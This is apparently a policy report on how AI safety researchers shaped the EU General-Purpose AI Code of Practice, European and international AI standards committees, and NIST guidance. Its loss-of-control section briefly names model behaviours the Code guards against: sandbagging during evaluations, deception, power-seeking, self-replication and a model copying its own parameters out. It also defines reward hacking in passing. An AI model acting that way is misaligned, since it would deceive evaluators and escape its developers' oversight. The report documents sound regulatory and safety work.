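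The third draft reversed course, making it harder for developers to excuse themselves from external assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed this but thought that the Code's safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft. Industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The think tank interface then proposed making external assessment the default and exempting a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

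The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is close to that proposal. Independent external evaluators must test each model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. The first is for a developer that fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, it must score at most negligibly higher than the older model on tests of relevant capabilities, so the developer of the most capable model will rarely be able to use this exception.

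The four weeks may not have come from interface, since the second draft already excused developers who had searched in good faith and found nobody, and other participants may have suggested the same period. It is safer to conclude that the drafters weakened the provision after developers objected, then restored most of it while developers were still objecting. The final text is still weaker than the first draft because the developer appoints the evaluators, whereas the first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester.

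### Protection for the testers

Researchers who probe a company's model without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith safety research. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, later became a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright.

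The drafters used the same term in their second draft, which committed developers of closed models to a "safe harbour regime" for outsiders who assess models already on the market. As one possible indicator of compliance, the draft suggested that assessors be free to publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. According to the accompanying note, few respondents had objected to this measure in the first draft.

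The final text no longer uses the name, but it is more specific. Developers must not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. They must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators must be able to see it. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their criteria. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

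This is probably the clearest case of a proposal from a research paper ending up in the Code, and it took about sixteen months. It is weaker evidence of whether researchers can win a dispute, since hardly anyone disputed the proposal.

### Safety frameworks

The Code's central duty is to write and follow a safety and security framework, which ties precautions to a model's capabilities. Safety researchers and companies developed the idea together. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, drawing on work by the evaluation group now called METR, and other leading developers later published their own.

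The first draft required a framework for each company and a report for each model. The second draft added much of the substance. Developers would define tiers of severity for each systemic risk they identified, including one they considered unacceptable, and list the precautions for each tier. They would also forecast when their models might reach tiers they had not yet reached. Where possible, the tiers would follow a fixed scale so that companies could be compared. The drafters also suggested performance indicators, such as reviewing every six months whether the framework was adequate and whether the company was following it.

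The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the performance indicators, and the drafters told participants not to expect them back. The final text omits the common scale. Developers must now review their frameworks at least once a year, and the only forecast they have to make is when a model will exceed the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

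The Code kept the basic structure. Its tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond the current model's reach. Developers must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for precautions that fail. If the risks are not acceptable, developers may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until they have reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

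But each developer still defines "acceptable" for itself and justifies that definition to the AI Office. A fixed scale would have let outsiders compare how much risk companies tolerate, and its loss seems to me the most serious of these cuts.

The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the drafters contributed. They made a voluntary practice more uniform and turned it into a way of complying with the law, but the leading companies would have had some kind of framework without the drafters.

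### Loss of control and the list of risks

Whether a risk is on the Code's compulsory list matters a good deal, because developers must always assess the listed risks but can decide for themselves whether most others are relevant.

The law firm DLA Piper lists six risks from the first draft: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, automated AI research became part of loss of control, leaving five. The final text omits discrimination, leaving four.

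Loss of control, the risk most closely associated with AI safety research, stayed on the Code's list of risks throughout the drafting, though many people outside the field regard it as speculative. The first draft described it, in the words of the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, as an "inability to control powerful autonomous" general-purpose AI. The second draft renamed it "loss of human oversight" and put quotation marks around the word "deceive". The final version restored the old name and defined the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and power-seeking.

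The same concern appears in parts of the final text that few people outside the field would have thought to write. Developers must try to prevent models from deceiving them during evaluations, for instance by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The definition of "insider threats" covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Developers must also isolate their models so that a model cannot copy its own parameters out of the company's systems.

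In the second draft, the drafters said they had chosen the listed risks partly by whether major international documents recognised them. One of the four documents they named was the interim version of the report that Bengio chaired and Privitera helped to write. The draft's separate list of dangerous capabilities, which includes long-term planning, persuasion and self-replication, closely resembles the one that Shevlane and colleagues published in 2023.

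However, Recital 110 of the AI Act already mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as models that copy themselves, so other drafters would probably have included something about control too. I doubt they would have written the passages on sandbagging or on models as insider threats. The researchers' influence is therefore easier to see in those details than in the list itself.

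### How discrimination left the list

The same recital mentions harmful bias and discrimination, so the law does not explain why that risk lost its place. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, blame lobbying. Euronews (2025) reported on their joint investigation when it came out on 30 April 2025.

The investigators obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, both companies asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft moved it to a category of other risks "for potential consideration". About two weeks after that draft, ANSA (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament had written to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen,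 accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law. Fortune (2025) noted that the critics included lawmakers who had helped to shape the Act.

The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters had their own reason to make it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination is not specific to them, since even a crude program for screening job applicants can discriminate. The chairs of the safety groups seem to have held this narrow view sincerely. In a statement published with the final text, they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

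Yet the definition was the same in November and December, when the drafters kept discrimination on the list. They changed their minds between December and March, perhaps because they heard a better legal argument or because they feared companies would refuse to sign. The published drafts are consistent with either explanation.

The final text softens the change a little. Developers must draw on a set of examples, including non-discrimination, when they list possible risks. They need to go further only if they conclude that discrimination is a systemic risk of their model.

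The shorter list of risks did not harm the aims of researchers worried about catastrophes, and may even have helped by concentrating attention on the risks that remained, but it was a clear defeat for digital rights organisations. Civil society groups did not all win or lose together, and the same change to the Code could be a success for both a safety researcher and a company.

### Who got into the room

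The investigation's broader complaint is that developers had greater access. They could attend the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these workshops in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) on the grounds that developers were the Code's main addressees. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

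About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through the online tool Slido and voted on one another's, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. According to MediaLaws, ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. In its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants, but the investigators' sources said that this did not happen. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and a participant from the free-speech organisation Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

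In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, with a few dozen among roughly a thousand participants. But participants did not vote on the text, so this mattered much less than it would in a parliament or a standards body's formal vote. An hour with the person writing a clause gives a group more influence than making up a large share of the audience.

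Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and much of its evidence comes from anonymous insiders, but the workshops are not in dispute, because the Commission announced them. Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, also held private meetings and published a list of them. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes two with OpenAI and one each with Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as meetings with publishers, a news agency and academics. Critics wrote in Tech Policy Press that the leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text near the end of the process.

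The investigators also questioned the role of the consultants that helped the AI Office run the process. These were Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which owns Intellera, works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included several of the largest technology companies.

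Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Most of the consultants' work was administrative, but the insiders said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The drafters had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions, so they may have seen some only in summary. The investigation gives no example of a summary that misrepresented a comment.

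The companies gained a great deal on copyright from all this access. A duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets acquired from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. One non-profit representative told the investigators that the industry had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The safety provisions held up better, partly because the researchers who wrote them were good at their job and perhaps also because the companies' lobbyists cared more about copyright.

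### A chair and a commenter

Safety researchers who sent in comments had far less influence than those who chaired a group. Commenters had about two weeks to respond to the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and had no right to a reply. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports complaints that the speed of the process and the technical knowledge it demanded kept some groups from taking part effectively. Safety researchers at least had the technical knowledge, which gave them an advantage over groups such as novelists' associations.

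Comments could still change the text. The first draft required a developer's report on a model to match the one the developer had used internally to decide on release. Some respondents warned that legal departments might start insisting on approving any research into systemic risks before it began. The drafters removed the requirement and explained why. Participants also noticed that the first draft mentioned "near misses" in one place but not in another, and the drafters added a line encouraging developers to report them.

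Both comments identified a specific defect, which set them apart from general appeals for stronger safety rules, and the first also described how the harm would come about. But the notes refer only to "some respondents", so they don't show whether a safety researcher, a company lawyer or both made the point. The Partnership on AI says it "contributed significantly" to the Code. That may be true, but any of several hundred organisations could say the same, and outsiders have no way to check it.

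The chairs did not get everything they wanted either. The second draft contained a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers, but the final chapter has no such commitment. The nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter instead asked the AI Office, in a joint statement, for a dedicated reporting channel. They also asked for regular updates to the Code, a better way of deciding which models pose systemic risk, and an expansion of the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The drafters could only recommend these measures, because the decisions were up to the Commission.

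Counterfactual influence, the difference one person made to the text, is smaller than either role suggests. If Bengio had declined, the AI Office would have appointed someone else, possibly another safety researcher with similar views. A chair should therefore be compared with the runner-up, and a commenter with everyone else who made the same point. As chair, a specialist in product-safety law, whom the critics on Verfassungsblog might have preferred, would have produced a very different chapter, while another researcher who co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* might have changed only a few sentences.

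Groups that disliked the drafts also had to decide whether to keep participating. Reporters Without Borders walked out. An anonymous civil society representative told the investigators that staying let the authorities "rubber stamp" the process, but that leaving might lead to an even weaker text.

### What only the drafters know

The drafters signed a declaration that forbids them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees. Their releases so far include the notes in the second draft, the statement on the final chapter and Peukert's list of meetings. The notes are the most useful, but they cover only one of the revisions.

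Without fuller accounts, outsiders cannot tell which of the nine wrote a given sentence, or whether the others resisted it. The AI Office gave legal advice throughout, so a provision might have been dropped because a company objected or because a Commission lawyer did. The final three months, when the drafters settled the wording that developers would sign, are the most important period and the least visible. Peukert's list shows that the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland discussed the final version in late June, about two weeks before the public saw it, but does not record what they asked for.

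Some of this could become public before 2030. The AI Office could publish the written submissions, and researchers could then check which phrases in the final text first appeared in a comment and who sent it. That would settle the question of interface's four weeks. The submissions would not show what was said in the workshops or what the drafters would have written without the comments.

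## What researchers can shape in European and international standards committees

CEN and CENELEC keep their working drafts confidential and do not name the people who write them. The only evidence of how far safety researchers have changed a European standard therefore comes from partial head counts, insiders' accounts and the few disputes that became public.

### Who sits on the committees

*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the most detailed public count of JTC 21's members by employer. Its investigators searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21 or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. The other 29 fell outside these categories. More than half of the company employees worked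 for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is incomplete because the investigators could not confirm every membership. The European Commission told them that more than 200 experts took part, but the committee's secretariat did not answer their request for a list, and the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC restricts what participants may reveal about who else attended.

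In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of JTC 21's experts. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. The committee's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC chaired (ETUC, 2025), ran the survey. The results are on a platform that requires a committee login, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or who counted as independent.

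The two counts may be compatible. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people, or 45%, worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If as few as seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry group would have been a bare majority. Consultants' interests are also the hardest of any members' to identify, because consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

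A few national standards bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted three of them.

| Committee | Members | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (sample) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | not given | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2 people |
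| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | not given | not given |

An officer of one national AI committee told the investigators that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A researcher who is prepared to write therefore joins a much smaller group than the listed membership, and may have far more influence than you would expect from one of 143 listed members.

Nobody has published a recent count of SC 42's participants by employer. A 2004 study of ISO as a whole found that half of participants were from industry or were consultants, and fewer than one in ten were academics. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that company employees, including some from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, led many of its working groups. People who attended both committees said they had the impression that SC 42 consisted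 almost entirely of large technology companies.

At least two AI safety organisations, SaferAI (through James Gealy) and the AI Standards Lab, work on these texts. Neither has the official standing in standard-setting that EU law gives to organisations representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. The EU helps to fund one organisation of each kind. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and ETUC, which represents workers, receives €366,000. A group concerned with catastrophic risk has to find its own money and take part through a national committee or a liaison.

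The European Commission names three other civil society organisations as active in JTC 21: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit. The Commission gives these only as examples and omits SaferAI, despite Gealy's role, so the list doesn't show how many safety groups take part.

### From a proposal to a clause

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies can respond with their internal policies, and the closer the standard stays to a company's policy, the less that company will have to change. A safety researcher could submit a written test protocol in the same way. This is probably the easiest stage at which to influence a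 standard, because nobody has a text to defend yet.

Later in the drafting, the force of a provision depends heavily on its verb. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Suppose a researcher gets a sentence about adversarial testing into the draft, and the group changes its "shall" to "should". The standard would still mention the testing, but a company could meet every requirement without doing it. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, so researchers should expect resistance on this point.

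A requirement must also satisfy the checklist that the European Commission uses before it cites a standard. The Commission says that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company behind it. Its reviewers could object on all three grounds to an invented clause such as "The provider shall have the system tested by competent experts," even though a safety researcher might think it obviously sensible. Readers will disagree about who is competent, two teams of experts will find different failures, and the clause is more about the testers than the system.

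Bisconti and Galisai suggest ways to write better clauses for standards. The same AI model can give different outputs to the same input, so they would define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property, not as identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the random seed and software versions for a baseline measurement, change the conditions in a controlled way, and report how much the result changed, with confidence intervals and the variation between runs and machines. Hazard analysis could start from known kinds of failure, including misuse of tools and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, the standard could require a staged release with monitoring.

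Under the proposal, numerical limits would come from standards for particular sectors rather than from a general AI standard, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The proposal does not describe JTC 21's drafts, but it shows where a machine learning researcher could be useful to a committee. Someone who has spent a career in standards may write excellent requirements without knowing how much a benchmark score varies between runs.

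### Seven countries and one line manager

Experts in a working group speak for themselves, but national standards bodies vote on the draft. This is a problem for organisations that work at European level. ETUC (2026) told committee officers in a presentation that CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members and that it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It has the right to submit an opinion, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

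A multinational company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from one company would defend each other's comments on behalf of different countries. An anonymous expert said they once saw people from seven countries raise their hands and give much the same opinion, then realised they all had the same line manager. Other sources suggested that large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, so a newcomer might well mistake a company's position for a consensus.

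No one has measured how common this is, and several of the witnesses are anonymous. But Dornier and Shrishak gave their names, and Microsoft's campaign for its document format, which Cihon described in 2019, relied on the same method.

Company employees also hold posts in the delegations, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of them. The rules require the head of a delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed. But a JTC 21 expert thought that how a delegate presents that position matters a lot, because a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly, or abstain in a way that encourages everyone else to object.

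Safety researchers could copy part of the companies' method. Shrishak advised sending the best people to Germany and France and settling the matter before it reaches the European level. Three or four researchers in different countries' mirror committees could propose the same replacement sentence, and if their committees agreed, it would become the position of several countries. The researchers would need to be open about working together, since hidden coordination is what they object to in the companies.

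### A dispute that the companies lost

Companies with many experts do not always get the standard they want. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard but failed to get JTC 21 to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard on quality management. They had started from a strong position, because a Microsoft employee had edited that text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the project.

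The opponents argued that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act covers products. They also objected to ISO's concept of risk, which would have allowed a company to weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the international text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and write the rest itself. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed such delays because they preferred to have the rules written at ISO. The resulting standard is EN 18286.

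The law probably helped the opponents most. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to fit it to a regulation. The Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the purpose, and a standard that the Commission will not cite is of little use to the companies that want it. These accounts do not identify the experts who objected, so safety researchers may or may not have been among them.

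The European Commission (2025) described its involvement in AI standards as "much more than usual". Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They warn the experts about wording that would prevent citation, but the Commission accepts that it has no power over technical content once a draft satisfies the law. Hennessy and Mügge find in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, especially over fundamental rights, and warn that such tactics could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly.

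These officials are few, and they listen to researchers. A researcher who can show them that a draft clause on robustness falls short of what the Act requires has a good chance of being heard, no matter how many companies prefer the clause as it is. The officials will help less with a clause that satisfies the Act but is poor engineering.

### A newcomer's first two months

Eva Marečková helps small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. In 2026 StandICT.eu, a programme that funds experts to take part in standards work, gave her a fellowship and access to a mentor, and she joined the JTC 21 working group on foundational and societal aspects of AI. Six months before she wrote about the experience, she had never taken part in a standards committee.

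Ten days after a Czech expert received access to a standards group's working documents, the group's minutes recorded a definition she had proposed, as part of settling open points on a draft standard. Seven weeks later, the record of the draft's public enquiry included seven formal comments from her. She and another Czech expert had merged their comments into one table, which the Czech standards body accepted without changes. Each of her comments began with an anonymised case of a business using AI and ended with replacement wording.

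Others have found it much harder to get in. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Marečková's ten days exclude the application and appointment she needed to gain access. Funding and a mentor must have helped her too. Still, the group examined a newcomer's proposal on its merits and adopted it, as Cihon thought such committees would.

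It is unclear how much she changed the standard. The group had an open point to settle, and she does not mention anyone opposing her definition. The minutes record a decision about a draft, which the group can still change. The seven comments are requests, and she does not report how the group answered them. StandICT.eu published the account to encourage applications, and it has less reason to publicise fellows whose proposals were not adopted. Comparing the standard, once it is published, with her definition and seven proposed wordings would be a better test, and she could do this herself.

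She also noticed that comments on the draft's logging part came overwhelmingly from a few large member states. A researcher in a small country may therefore find a mirror committee that has few comments of its own and is open to someone who brings a prepared table of them, but that committee represents only one of 34 members.

Gealy's position in the risk management project is stronger than Marečková's, since a project leader sees every version of the text and every objection to it. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the group had dealt with requests to reconsider its clauses on definitions and on the risk management system, and was working through similar requests about the risk management process. Someone who helps lead this work for months surely affects the result. But a leader's job is to bring the group to agreement,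 which limits how hard they can push a personal view, and the committee's confidentiality prevents outsiders from tracing any particular sentence to Gealy.

### Latecomers after October 2025

By autumn 2025 the standards had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission had extended it to August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides shown to a working party of national officials, listed as one difficulty that many of JTC 21's experts were new to drafting standards. The slides included a request that national bodies support these newcomers and ensure high-quality comments.

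The October measures went much further. They gave six late drafts to a small drafting group and made it possible to skip the formal vote. Someone who joined JTC 21 a month later could no longer help draft those six texts. They would see each one only when the drafting group sent it to the working group for information and final comments, after its structure was settled. They could comment again at public enquiry, but their comments might have no effect until the next edition.

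The lack of a later vote also weakens the national bodies, because a working group has more reason to accommodate their comments when they can still vote "no". Without that vote, a country has to use its leverage at the enquiry. A researcher who finds a serious defect must then persuade the mirror committee to reject the whole draft, because a "yes" with comments may change nothing in the first edition. This is difficult when more than half the committee's members come from industry and many are impatient for a standard they can follow.

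According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups objected to the measures. In response, the chair of JTC 21 worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took these concerns into account. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. It added that every draft would still go to its working group and that the enquiry would stay open to all stakeholders.

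Everyone kept the right to comment, but latecomers lost much of the assurance that someone would act on their comments before publication, and CEN-CENELEC's defence does not really address that loss. The measures may still have been justified. Without standards, companies would have had to interpret the Act themselves, and large companies can afford lawyers for that more easily than small ones. If at most a handful of people were writing each text anyway, using a small drafting group also changed less than it appears to. The measures did not shut newcomers out altogether, since Marečková joined after them.

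ETUC reported that a new delivery calendar at JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen set strict time limits for resolving comments. Such limits favour comments that the group can accept quickly, such as a request to change a word that supplies the replacement. A researcher who thinks that a whole clause rests on a mistaken idea of how models fail needs a long discussion, and will probably be told that it must wait for the next edition.

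### Generative AI in SC 42

JTC 21 can often start from an international text. More than a third of the standards it was developing in late 2024 were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC ones, according to a progress chart that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. The chart named an editor for seven of the international texts, and for six of them the editor came from a company. Wording that a researcher gets into an SC 42 document, or that nobody challenges there, can therefore end up in a European standard.

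SC 42 is large. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) counts 44 published standards and 48 in development. Several of the projects that ETUC listed in November 2025 are close to the interests of safety researchers:

- a technical specification on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7
- a companion specification on assessing the quality of systems that generate text from prompts, which is the one Gealy edits
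- guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 25568
- a framework for reporting AI incidents, ISO/IEC 25870
- planned amendments to two basic standards on AI concepts, to add terms for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own

None of the titles on ETUC's list mentions loss of control or help with building weapons, though the guidance on generative AI could cover both.

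These projects are more relevant to frontier models than most of JTC 21's work, but they have less force. An expert active in both committees said that, because of lobbying by technology companies, ISO/IEC texts often contained only recommendations. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," the expert explained. Companies have less reason to oppose a recommendation, so a researcher may find it easier to get good material into an SC 42 document than to get anyone to follow it. The documents could still help a regulator or customer who wants to know what a competent red team does.

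Access is also harder at the international level. The organisations that EU law recognises have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, and Dornier said that following both levels would require them to double their resources. None of the newsletter's contributors managed to attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person. Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts at JTC 21 meetings would say they were going to discuss a document in SC 42, which excluded everyone who could not take part in SC 42.

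### At the end of 2026

EN 18286 has been in force as a harmonised standard since October 2026. Its working group had agreed unanimously on the draft before the public enquiry, so the enquiry was an outside researcher's main chance to influence the first edition. CEN-CENELEC has said that where it skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will start preparing the next version immediately after publication. A researcher who joins JTC 21 now could be there when work on the second edition starts, and so be better placed than those who joined in the last months of the first.

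In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time it takes to set a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than four, so the AI work may already meet that target, depending on when the count begins. A shorter process would let researchers take part without committing for as long. Outsiders would lose nothing if the Commission checked and cited standards faster, but less time for drafting and resolving comments would give them fewer chances to change the text.

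Better evidence about who influences these texts may depend on the outcome of a complaint that Corporate Europe Observatory made to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group said the Commission was not ensuring enough openness. It wanted the public to see the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants, and the minutes and working documents of its groups.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not hold minutes or a list of affiliations. It argued that a draft standard is not part of EU law until the Commission cites it, and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them. That is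 a fair argument against barring those companies, but it doesn't justify concealing which experts work for them.

In April the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The Court has not decided whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration and published its request for more transparency two days later.

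The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission would have to persuade CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies with their own rules. If the two bodies published minutes and affiliations, outsiders could trace a proposal like Marečková's from the meeting where she made it to the published clause. They could also count how many of the countries supporting an amendment had sent employees of the same company.

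## What researchers contribute to national guidance

A researcher who comments on NIST's guidance has to convince only the agency's staff, rather than a working group and then the countries that vote on its draft, so one good submission may be enough to change the guidance. But the guidance is voluntary, and the next government can rewrite it.

### Writing to NIST

NIST makes it easy to comment on draft guidance. Amironesei and Dunietz's (2026) draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, covers how developers should describe their models and datasets. They accept comments as an email, a marked-up copy, a bulleted list or a letter. They offer an optional template, welcome replacement wording, and ask people who used an AI assistant to write their comments to say so. According to Dunietz's slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST also gathers views through its AI consortium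 and through listening sessions that outside groups organise.

Submissions on the draft become part of the public record, so anyone can compare them with the next version. JTC 21's confidentiality rules prevent this kind of comparison for its own drafts.

Some submissions take little work because the research is already finished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft guidance for running benchmark tests of language models. On the last day, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings from its authors' recent research on how reliable AI agents are. They had done that research for other reasons, so even a small chance of improving the guidance might justify the time spent writing the comment.

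### Catastrophic risk in the risk management framework

In 2022 NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Anthony Barrett and colleagues wrote detailed recommendations for it. They wanted organisations to include catastrophic risks in their risk assessments, consider misuse and unintended uses, and report what they found. Cihon cited Barrett's work with NIST that year as an example of how one person could bring safety expertise to such a body.

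NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. This was strong advice for a US government document of the time, and Barrett's group would have wanted it. But NIST had already said that it needed practical guidance on catastrophic risks, so it might have written something similar without the group's input.

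NIST's framework is general, and much of the detail is in other documents. Barrett and others at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a "profile", a companion document that applies the framework to general-purpose AI. They could decide what to include because the document was their own. It has less authority than NIST's text, but developers who already use the framework can adopt it without learning a new system.

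### A draft before and after comments

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it submits to standards bodies as proposals. NIST says people kept telling it that AI standards were needed sooner and had to draw on a wider range of expertise. These aims tend to conflict in a committee, so NIST collects outside views first. It publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a draft, and takes more comments before submitting it.

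NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) set out the proposed standard on documenting datasets and models, with comments due by 17 October 2025. Amironesei and Dunietz's draft followed in July 2026. Readers can compare it with the comments from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, and from BSA, a trade association of software companies.

According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT mainly objected that NIST had left out the documentation of whole AI systems, including user interfaces and third-party components. CDT argued that many of the most significant risks arise from how the parts interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. It said NIST should acknowledge the importance of system documentation, rather than exclude it, and make clear that future work would focus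 on it.

NIST did roughly the minimum in its July draft. It still excludes whole systems, but says it has left them to "future work" because documentation practices at that level are less mature. Amironesei and Dunietz also cite a "dearth of literature for standardization to build on", which is hard to reconcile with the frameworks that CDT had found. They define a model as its architecture and parameters only, so the model template does not cover the separate filters that check its output. Safety researchers have reason to care because such filters are among the main defences against misuse. NIST invites reviewers to suggest a way to include the filters without covering entire systems.

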